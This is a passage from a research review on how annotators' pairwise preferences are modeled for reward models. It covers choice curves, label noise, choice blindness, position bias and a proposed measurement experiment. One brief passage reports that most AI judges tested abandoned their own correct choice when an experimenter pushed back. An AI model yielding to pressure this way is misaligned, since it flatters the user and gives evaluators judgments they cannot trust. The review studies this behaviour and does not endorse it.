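- The skipping teacher declined to answer when neither clip had a high enough reward.
- The short-sighted teacher gave more weight to the end of a clip, so that each step counted 10% less than the next.

Two learning methods that used the Bradley-Terry loss did fairly well with the perfect, tied and skipping teachers but often did badly with the mistaken and random ones. Yet only the random teacher chose as the loss assumes. The perfect teacher's curve is a step from 0 to 100%, very unlike a logistic curve. On the harder walking task, a four-legged robot learned better from the tied or skipping teacher than from the perfect one.

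These results suggest that when labels are limited, wrong answers can do more damage than a wrong curve. They do not isolate the effect of the curve, because each teacher also supplied a different amount of information.

### Using only the direction of a preference

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) removes the curve from training and never estimates how much better one behaviour is than another. The method makes a small random change to a robot's policy and has a judge compare the old and new behaviour. If the judge prefers the new behaviour, the method moves the policy in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves the policy the opposite way.

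They tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. One judge followed a logistic curve. For the other, the chance of choosing the better run rose in a straight line until it reached 100%. Three of the competing methods assumed a logistic curve: online DPO, a separate reward model with reinforcement learning, and ZPG, which makes random changes like Sign-SZPO but uses the curve to estimate the size of each improvement. A fourth, an evolution strategy, made random changes and kept whichever policy the judge preferred. These are the average final returns, where higher is better:

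| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic judge | HalfCheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the linear judge, ZPG's return fell by 22% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by only 3% and 2%. When the logistic curve was correct, ZPG did 9% better than Sign-SZPO on HalfCheetah because Sign-SZPO ignores the size of a preference, but the two were almost equal on Hopper.

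A wrong curve did not always reduce the return. Online DPO's return fell by 43% on HalfCheetah but only 3% on Hopper, which is within the range of uncertainty. The reward model's return on Hopper did not change, but this is weak evidence because the method had done badly there even with the correct curve. The evolution strategy assumes no curve, yet its return fell by 22% on Hopper and rose by a third on HalfCheetah. Some of the changes in the table must therefore come from differences between the judges' answers or from chance, rather than from a mistaken assumption about the curve.

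Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to step size. With the wrong curve, ZPG still moves the policy in a useful direction but often too far, so a lower learning rate could eventually lead it to an equally good policy. A method that relies on direction alone still needs judges who can detect small improvements. In their theory, if the slope of the choice curve at zero is halved, each step needs about four times as many comparisons to keep the same error from noisy votes. If the curve were flat around zero, the guarantee would not apply.

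### Learning the curve along with the policy

Sign-SZPO gives up information about spacing, but other methods estimate the curve from the votes. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between fitting the items' scores and fitting a curve of any shape that never falls. Kallus adapts older methods from econometrics to train a policy directly without assuming a curve. One of his methods, PSPO, finds the best non-falling curve for each candidate policy. Another, OSPO, estimates the curve by averaging the votes on pairs whose gaps are similar under the current policy, then adjusts the policy to fit the votes better.

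These methods rely on gaps adding up along chains of responses, so they need prompts with at least three possible responses and a wide variety of gaps.

Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices among ten actions, using 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 runs. For a gap g, the chance of choosing the better action was

P = ½σ(4(g − s)) + ½σ(4(g + s))

When s is 0, this is a steep but ordinary logistic curve, with a slope of 1 at zero. When s is 1.5, the slope at zero is only 0.01, so the curve is nearly flat there. The better action then wins 52% of the time at a gap of 0.75, 75% at a gap of 1.5 and 98% at a gap of 2.25. This resembles a threshold in annotators' judgments, but a strong habit of favouring one position would produce exactly the same curve if the options were shown in random order.

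All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the curve became flatter around zero, DPO's policies earned less and less reward. OSPO did best at every setting, so in this simulation not assuming a logistic curve did no harm even when the curve was logistic. PSPO earned less than OSPO, but its results hardly changed with the shape of the curve. It declined slightly at the flattest settings, probably because votes on close pairs then contain almost no information for any method to use.

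## Do judgments of quality behave like sensory judgments, and how could one check?

When people choose between snacks, gambles or pictures, their choices follow smooth S-shaped curves much like those for judgments of weights and lights. But what people value can drift within a single session, and which of two chatbot answers they prefer can depend on whether they read or hear them. A logistic curve might therefore fit annotators' choices well on one occasion even though the quality gaps it estimates between answers don't hold on another. An experiment with about 8,000 comparisons could test most of the alternatives.

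### The case against the analogy

Urban's 104 g cylinder was 4 g heavier than the standard regardless of who lifted it or how Urban worded the question, but the quality of a chatbot answer has no such independent measure. One answer can be more accurate but less friendly than another, and annotators may not decide how to weigh accuracy against friendliness until someone asks them to compare the two.

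Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, support this last point with evidence from survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, as if they had no opinion to report. Other researchers found that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. One annotator may also take a word like "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

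Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They worry about people who have no preference, or whose answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation. A Bradley-Terry model would still fit latent scores to those answers, but the scores would not measure anything developers want.

When teaching psychophysics, Thurstone found it more interesting to ask students which of two offences was more serious than which of two weights was heavier. Seriousness has no physical measure, so Thurstone's test of a theory used only the choices. The theory should be able to recover missing entries in the table of choice shares from the remaining ones. If a single scale passes this test, it does not matter that quality has many dimensions, because people evidently combine them into something like one number when they choose.

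The test is weaker evidence about whether people's standards are stable. If each person judges once, the table can pass even though many would answer differently next week, as long as the overall shares stay the same. Thurstone later worked on a method that deals with this better. It assumes only that one person's repeated judgments vary normally, and estimates from the data how tastes vary across a population. He doubted, for instance, that liking for artichokes or oysters would follow a normal curve across people.

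Sensory observers are also less stable than the objection implies. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people discriminated less precisely when the stimuli covered a wider range, and people choosing between a gamble and a sure amount showed the same pattern. The slope of an observer's psychometric function therefore depends partly on the other stimuli in the experiment. *Noise in Cognition* reviews work on perception in which sensory noise alone could not explain the data, so researchers had to add response noise, including occasional lapses, to their models.

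### Curves for snacks, gambles and pictures

*The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* (Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues, 2019) allows an unusually direct comparison, because the same 30 people did a sensory task and a value task. In the first, they judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow. In the second, they chose which of two snacks they would rather eat, after an auction measured how much each person valued each snack. In both tasks, people chose more consistently and more quickly as the difference in colour or value grew. Their choice curves were comparable, and drift-diffusion models fitted both tasks about equally well.

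The best-fitting version of the model let the boundaries move closer together during a decision and rescaled the evidence, so these curves need not be exactly logistic.

Researchers have found similar curves for other goods. *The formation of preference in risky choice* plotted choices between gambles against the difference in expected value, for the whole group and for each participant. People tended to choose the gamble with the higher expected value, and decided faster when the difference was large. When one gamble offered both a larger prize and a better chance of winning it, they chose it 97% of the time. If the errors came from lapses in which people guessed, they lapsed on about 6% of these trials. *Looking Time Predicts Choice but Not Aesthetic Value* fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices against differences in their aesthetic ratings. In *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation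 in economic decisions*, monkeys chose between varying amounts of two juices, and their choices followed an S-shaped curve. In one session, a monkey treated a drop of its preferred juice as worth about 4.1 drops of the other.

These results are good evidence that choices between valued goods are graded, but weak evidence for the logistic curve in particular, because the researchers mostly fitted one S-shaped curve without comparing it with others.

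The horizontal axis is also measured less reliably than Urban's. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the snack choices. People picked the snack they had said they would pay more for in only 64% of choices. For 26 of the 30 people, values inferred from their other choices predicted a choice better than their stated prices did. Errors in the stated values flatten a choice curve, so part of its shallow slope comes from poor measurement of value rather than careless choosing.

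Having people rate items more than once gives a measure of noise that doesn't come from the choices themselves. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated each food twice before choosing between pairs, without knowing that a second round of ratings was coming. They chose less consistently when their two ratings of the foods had differed more, which supports Thurstone's idea that items differ in discriminal dispersion. But the variability in ratings had no reliable effect on people's confidence, so asking annotators how sure they are may fail to identify ambiguous responses.

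Similar curves can also come from different processes. Bakkour and colleagues tested patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions, which are important for memory. The patients chose between snacks more erratically and much more slowly than healthy people, but were not impaired in this way with the coloured dots. *Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus* found that larger differences between options made people more consistent and faster in both perceptual and value-based choices, but it reports that the left superior frontal sulcus has a role specifically in perceptual ones. A reward model needs only the choice curve, so a different mechanism is not a problem in itself. But if value depends on what people happen to remember, it is more likely to change between occasions.

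### Values that move between choices

Some of the snack pairs came up twice. Zylberberg and colleagues found that people were less likely to repeat their choice the more trials came in between, so their preferences changed even within a session. A simple rule captured much of the change. After each choice, it raises the value of the chosen snack and lowers the value of the rejected one by the same amount. The best-fitting amount averaged $0.18, on a scale from $0 to $3. The updated values predicted both choices and response times better than the stated values did, although the researchers had not used response times to set them.

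Thurstone's discriminal dispersion can include such changes, but its size then depends on how far apart in time the judgments are. If someone judged the same pair ten times in an hour, their choices would probably be more one-sided than if they spread the ten judgments over a month, and a Bradley-Terry fit would give a larger gap between the two items.

Changing standards also affect some pairs more than others. *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice* considers variation in people's preferences as well as random error in their responses. Someone whose taste for risk changes from day to day will sometimes prefer a risky gamble and sometimes a safe one, but will always prefer a gamble with both a larger prize and better odds. Similarly, an annotator who cares most about accuracy today and warmth tomorrow will still choose an answer that has more of both. A single logistic slope for all pairs would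 not describe this annotator, even if it fitted the average pair well.

### Do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM's 100-point ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In 44 cases, a person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. The researchers judged that 25 of these cases involved content too trivial for anyone to have a real preference about, and that in 14 the person had made up a preference on the spot.

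These cases don't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for being large. A rating may also have changed because of the other answers on the screen, or because the rater's criterion shifted. Such a shift would often cancel out in a comparison.

Another analysis used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For prompts that meant the same thing but used different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When one prompt in a pair should have been rated more harmful, people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other in 8% of cases. The analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs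 were equivalent.

In the paper, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts into themes such as privacy, then compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a mild privacy request 20 and a serious one 90 could therefore count as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings a week later.

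The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did, so changing the panel was bound to change some majorities. In simulated panels of five, 17 prompts changed their majority label when the panels came only from the more consistent half, and 11 did when they came only from the less consistent half. These changes are good evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but they do not show that 18.6% of the original labels were noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

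### Choice blindness

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. On four trials per person, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify the choice. In 91% of these 200 trials, people did not object. In 42 trials they gave reasons that fitted only the answer they had rejected, and in 69 their reasons fitted the answer they had chosen. Most of the remaining justifications were too vague to match to either.

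Psychologists call this choice blindness, and had already found it with photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of switches. It is evidence that people poorly remember what they chose and why. It is weaker evidence that the original choice was arbitrary, because a person could compare two answers carefully, pick the better one and then forget the details. In ordinary annotation, the label is recorded before the annotator forgets, and nobody switches it.

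The participants' original choices may be more worrying, because they agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time. If both sets of labels were equally accurate and every pair equally hard, people would pick the better response about 67% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.7, well below one JND.

AI judges were not a reliable substitute. Nine of the fifteen language models Wu tested almost always corrected a false statement about which answer they had picked. But when the experimenter disagreed and suggested reconsidering, the typical model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

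### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

Wu also flipped some of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. In a model with 86 million parameters, flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap required flipping 32.6%. Accuracy barely changed. In the smaller model, flipping 10% of labels lowered it by 0.9 percentage points, and flipping 30% lowered it by 4.5.

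The Bradley-Terry model predicts this general pattern, because randomly flipping labels shrinks the gaps without changing their order. With enough data, flipping 16% of the labels would halve a gap of 2.7, and flipping 25% would halve a very small one. The larger model's figure is higher than both, so something besides the proportion of flipped labels must have affected it, perhaps the single pass through the training data.

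When the labels were flipped on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model disagreed with the original model on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when they were flipped on the 30% with the largest gaps. Real annotators probably cause less disagreement than the small-gap flips did, because a person who can't tell two answers apart guesses, and about half of those guesses will be right.

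When Wu flipped half of all labels, the labels no longer contained any information about quality, so choosing the highest-scored of 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random. The highest score still rose as the reward model had more answers to choose from, and the model tended to score longer answers higher.

### The same words, read and heard

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people judge pairs of chatbot answers to 100 prompts. Half read the answers and half heard a synthetic voice read them. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items. Reliability was 0.24 for one reader's ratings and 0.31 for one listener's. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. Neither difference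 between text and audio was statistically significant.

Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. If both groups had the same underlying preferences, and differences between answers were as reliable as the ratings, they should have agreed on about 78. That figure may be too high, because the difference in quality between two answers to the same prompt can be harder to measure than the quality of each answer. Even so, this is one of the stronger results against treating quality as a fixed property of a text. A reward model trained on readers' choices may work poorly for a voice assistant.

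People also rated the second answer more favourably, whether they read or heard it. This bias may not be the constant shift assumed in the earlier examples. In *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference*, people saw the options in a gamble one after another. The researchers' model attributes the effect of order to noise in working memory, which pulls the perceived size of an option towards what people expect. If judgments of answers work the same way, order could lower the rating of an excellent answer and raise that of a poor one.

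### A proposal for measuring annotators' curves

None of these experiments measures the curve for response quality against gaps known in advance. The experiment proposed below would do so with 20 annotators, each making 400 comparisons.

A team would write two good answers to each of several dozen prompts. It would then make a series of versions of each answer with zero to five small flaws, such as a vague phrase or a missing detail, much like a short row of Luce's coffee cups. *Comparing utility functions between risky and riskless choice in rhesus monkeys* used a similar method with juice, in amounts that differed by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 ml around various midpoints, to measure how the juice's value to the monkeys grew with volume.

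If latent scores exist, the five gaps between neighbouring versions must add up to the gap between the best version and the worst, so they average one fifth of it even if some flaws are worse than others. The team would use a pilot to find flaws that give a gap of about 1 between the best and worst versions.

| Pairs | Per annotator | Total | What they test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of flaws | 40 | 800 | Position bias and the tie threshold |
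| One small flaw apart | 80 | 1,600 | Smooth curve or flat stretch near zero |
| Five flaws apart, versions of one answer | 80 | 1,600 | Rao and Kupper's model of ties or Davidson's |
| Five flaws apart, different answers | 80 | 1,600 | Shared noise between similar responses |
| One serious factual error | 70 | 1,400 | Limited attention |
| Sense and nonsense | 50 | 1,000 | Lapses |

Half the trials of each kind would allow ties, and the other half would force a choice. Annotators would see the same mix of pairs in every session, since their precision may depend on the range of items they see. The spread of gaps between paired items also matters, because Wichmann and Hill showed in *The psychometric function* that the placement of trials strongly affects how reliable the confidence intervals are.

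If the two ends of the ladder differ by 1 on the logistic scale, the better version wins 73% of forced choices between them. For versions one flaw apart, a smooth logistic curve predicts that the better one wins about 55% of the time, and a flat stretch predicts 50%. Distinguishing these predictions takes about 790 forced choices, and the plan provides 800. A result near 55% would rule out a flat stretch one flaw wide, but not a tie threshold that applies to noisy perceptions.

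**Ties.** In the earlier example, annotators call half of all equal pairs ties. A response that wins 75% of forced choices should then win 83% of decisive votes under Rao and Kupper's model and 75% under Davidson's. About 370 forced choices and 620 trials with a tie option would distinguish the two models. If annotators called only 21% of equal pairs ties, the test would need about 2,000 forced choices and 2,000 decisive votes, so the instructions should encourage annotators to use ties freely.

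**Similar responses.** To compare different answers fairly, the experimenter would put the flaws sometimes in one answer and sometimes in the other. If the choice curve is 37% steeper for near-copies than for different answers, as it was for versions of one chatbot in the Arena votes, the better response should win 80% of the time between near-copies and 73% between different answers. Detecting this difference takes about 640 forced choices for each kind of pair.

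**Attention.** For half the serious errors, annotators would see a note identifying the fact they need to check. If Xing's account is right, their choices should be much more one-sided when the note is present, even though the answers are the same.

**Lapses.** An annotator who makes no mistakes on 50 obvious pairs probably has an error rate below Wichmann and Hill's limit of 6%. Broukhim and colleagues gave each person only one such pair, and 9% of readers and 13% of listeners preferred the nonsense option. One pair can filter out some careless people but can't measure anyone's lapse rate.

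Each annotator would judge 200 pairs twice, half of them in the same order both times and half with the order swapped. Half the repeats would come later in the same session and the rest a week later. That gives about 1,000 forced repeats at each delay, enough to detect a fall in agreement from 70% to 64%. If agreement falls only when the order changes, position bias is the likely cause, but if it falls with time, preferences are drifting.

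The analysis must include a term for position bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *OSCAR* that omitting it multiplies a judge's estimated slope near zero quality difference by about 1 − D², even when every pair appears in both orders. D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equal responses minus the rate at which it picks the second. If the judge picks the first 64% of the time, the slope shrinks by about 8%, and at 90% it shrinks by about 64%. In data from 15 AI judges, the observed shrinkage closely matched the formula.

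If an annotator's true slope were 1, a separate fit for that annotator would place it between about 0.75 and 1.25. That is good enough to detect large differences in precision, but not to determine the exact shape of one person's curve. Annotators could also rate some responses twice, as in the experiment by Brus and colleagues, to identify ambiguous ones independently. Having each annotator make 200 quick judgments of coloured dots would help test whether judgments of quality behave like sensory judgments, by showing whether the same people lapse or drift more when they judge text.

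Readers in Broukhim and colleagues' study took 79 seconds per pair, including ratings. At that speed, 8,000 comparisons would take about 176 hours, or nearly 9 hours per annotator, and cost about $2,100 at the $12 an hour those readers earned. These numbers are minimums, because repeated judgments of the same responses are not fully independent. A team should simulate the whole design before recruiting anyone.

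The plan would not settle whether the curve is logistic or normal. Distinguishing the two would take about 1,900 votes on each of three linked pairs even without lapses, as calculated earlier, or another 125 hours. The fit would also have to estimate each annotator's slope.

Existing datasets contain some of what such a check needs. Broukhim and colleagues' public data include both presentation orders, ties, ratings and decision times. MultiPref has several labels per pair, with response times and strength ratings, while PRISM and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* include some repeated judgments by the same person. Chatbot Arena includes many ties. These datasets lack pairs whose difference in quality researchers set in advance, and they have too few repeats per person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but with that few, a measured agreement rate of 75% could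 easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low.
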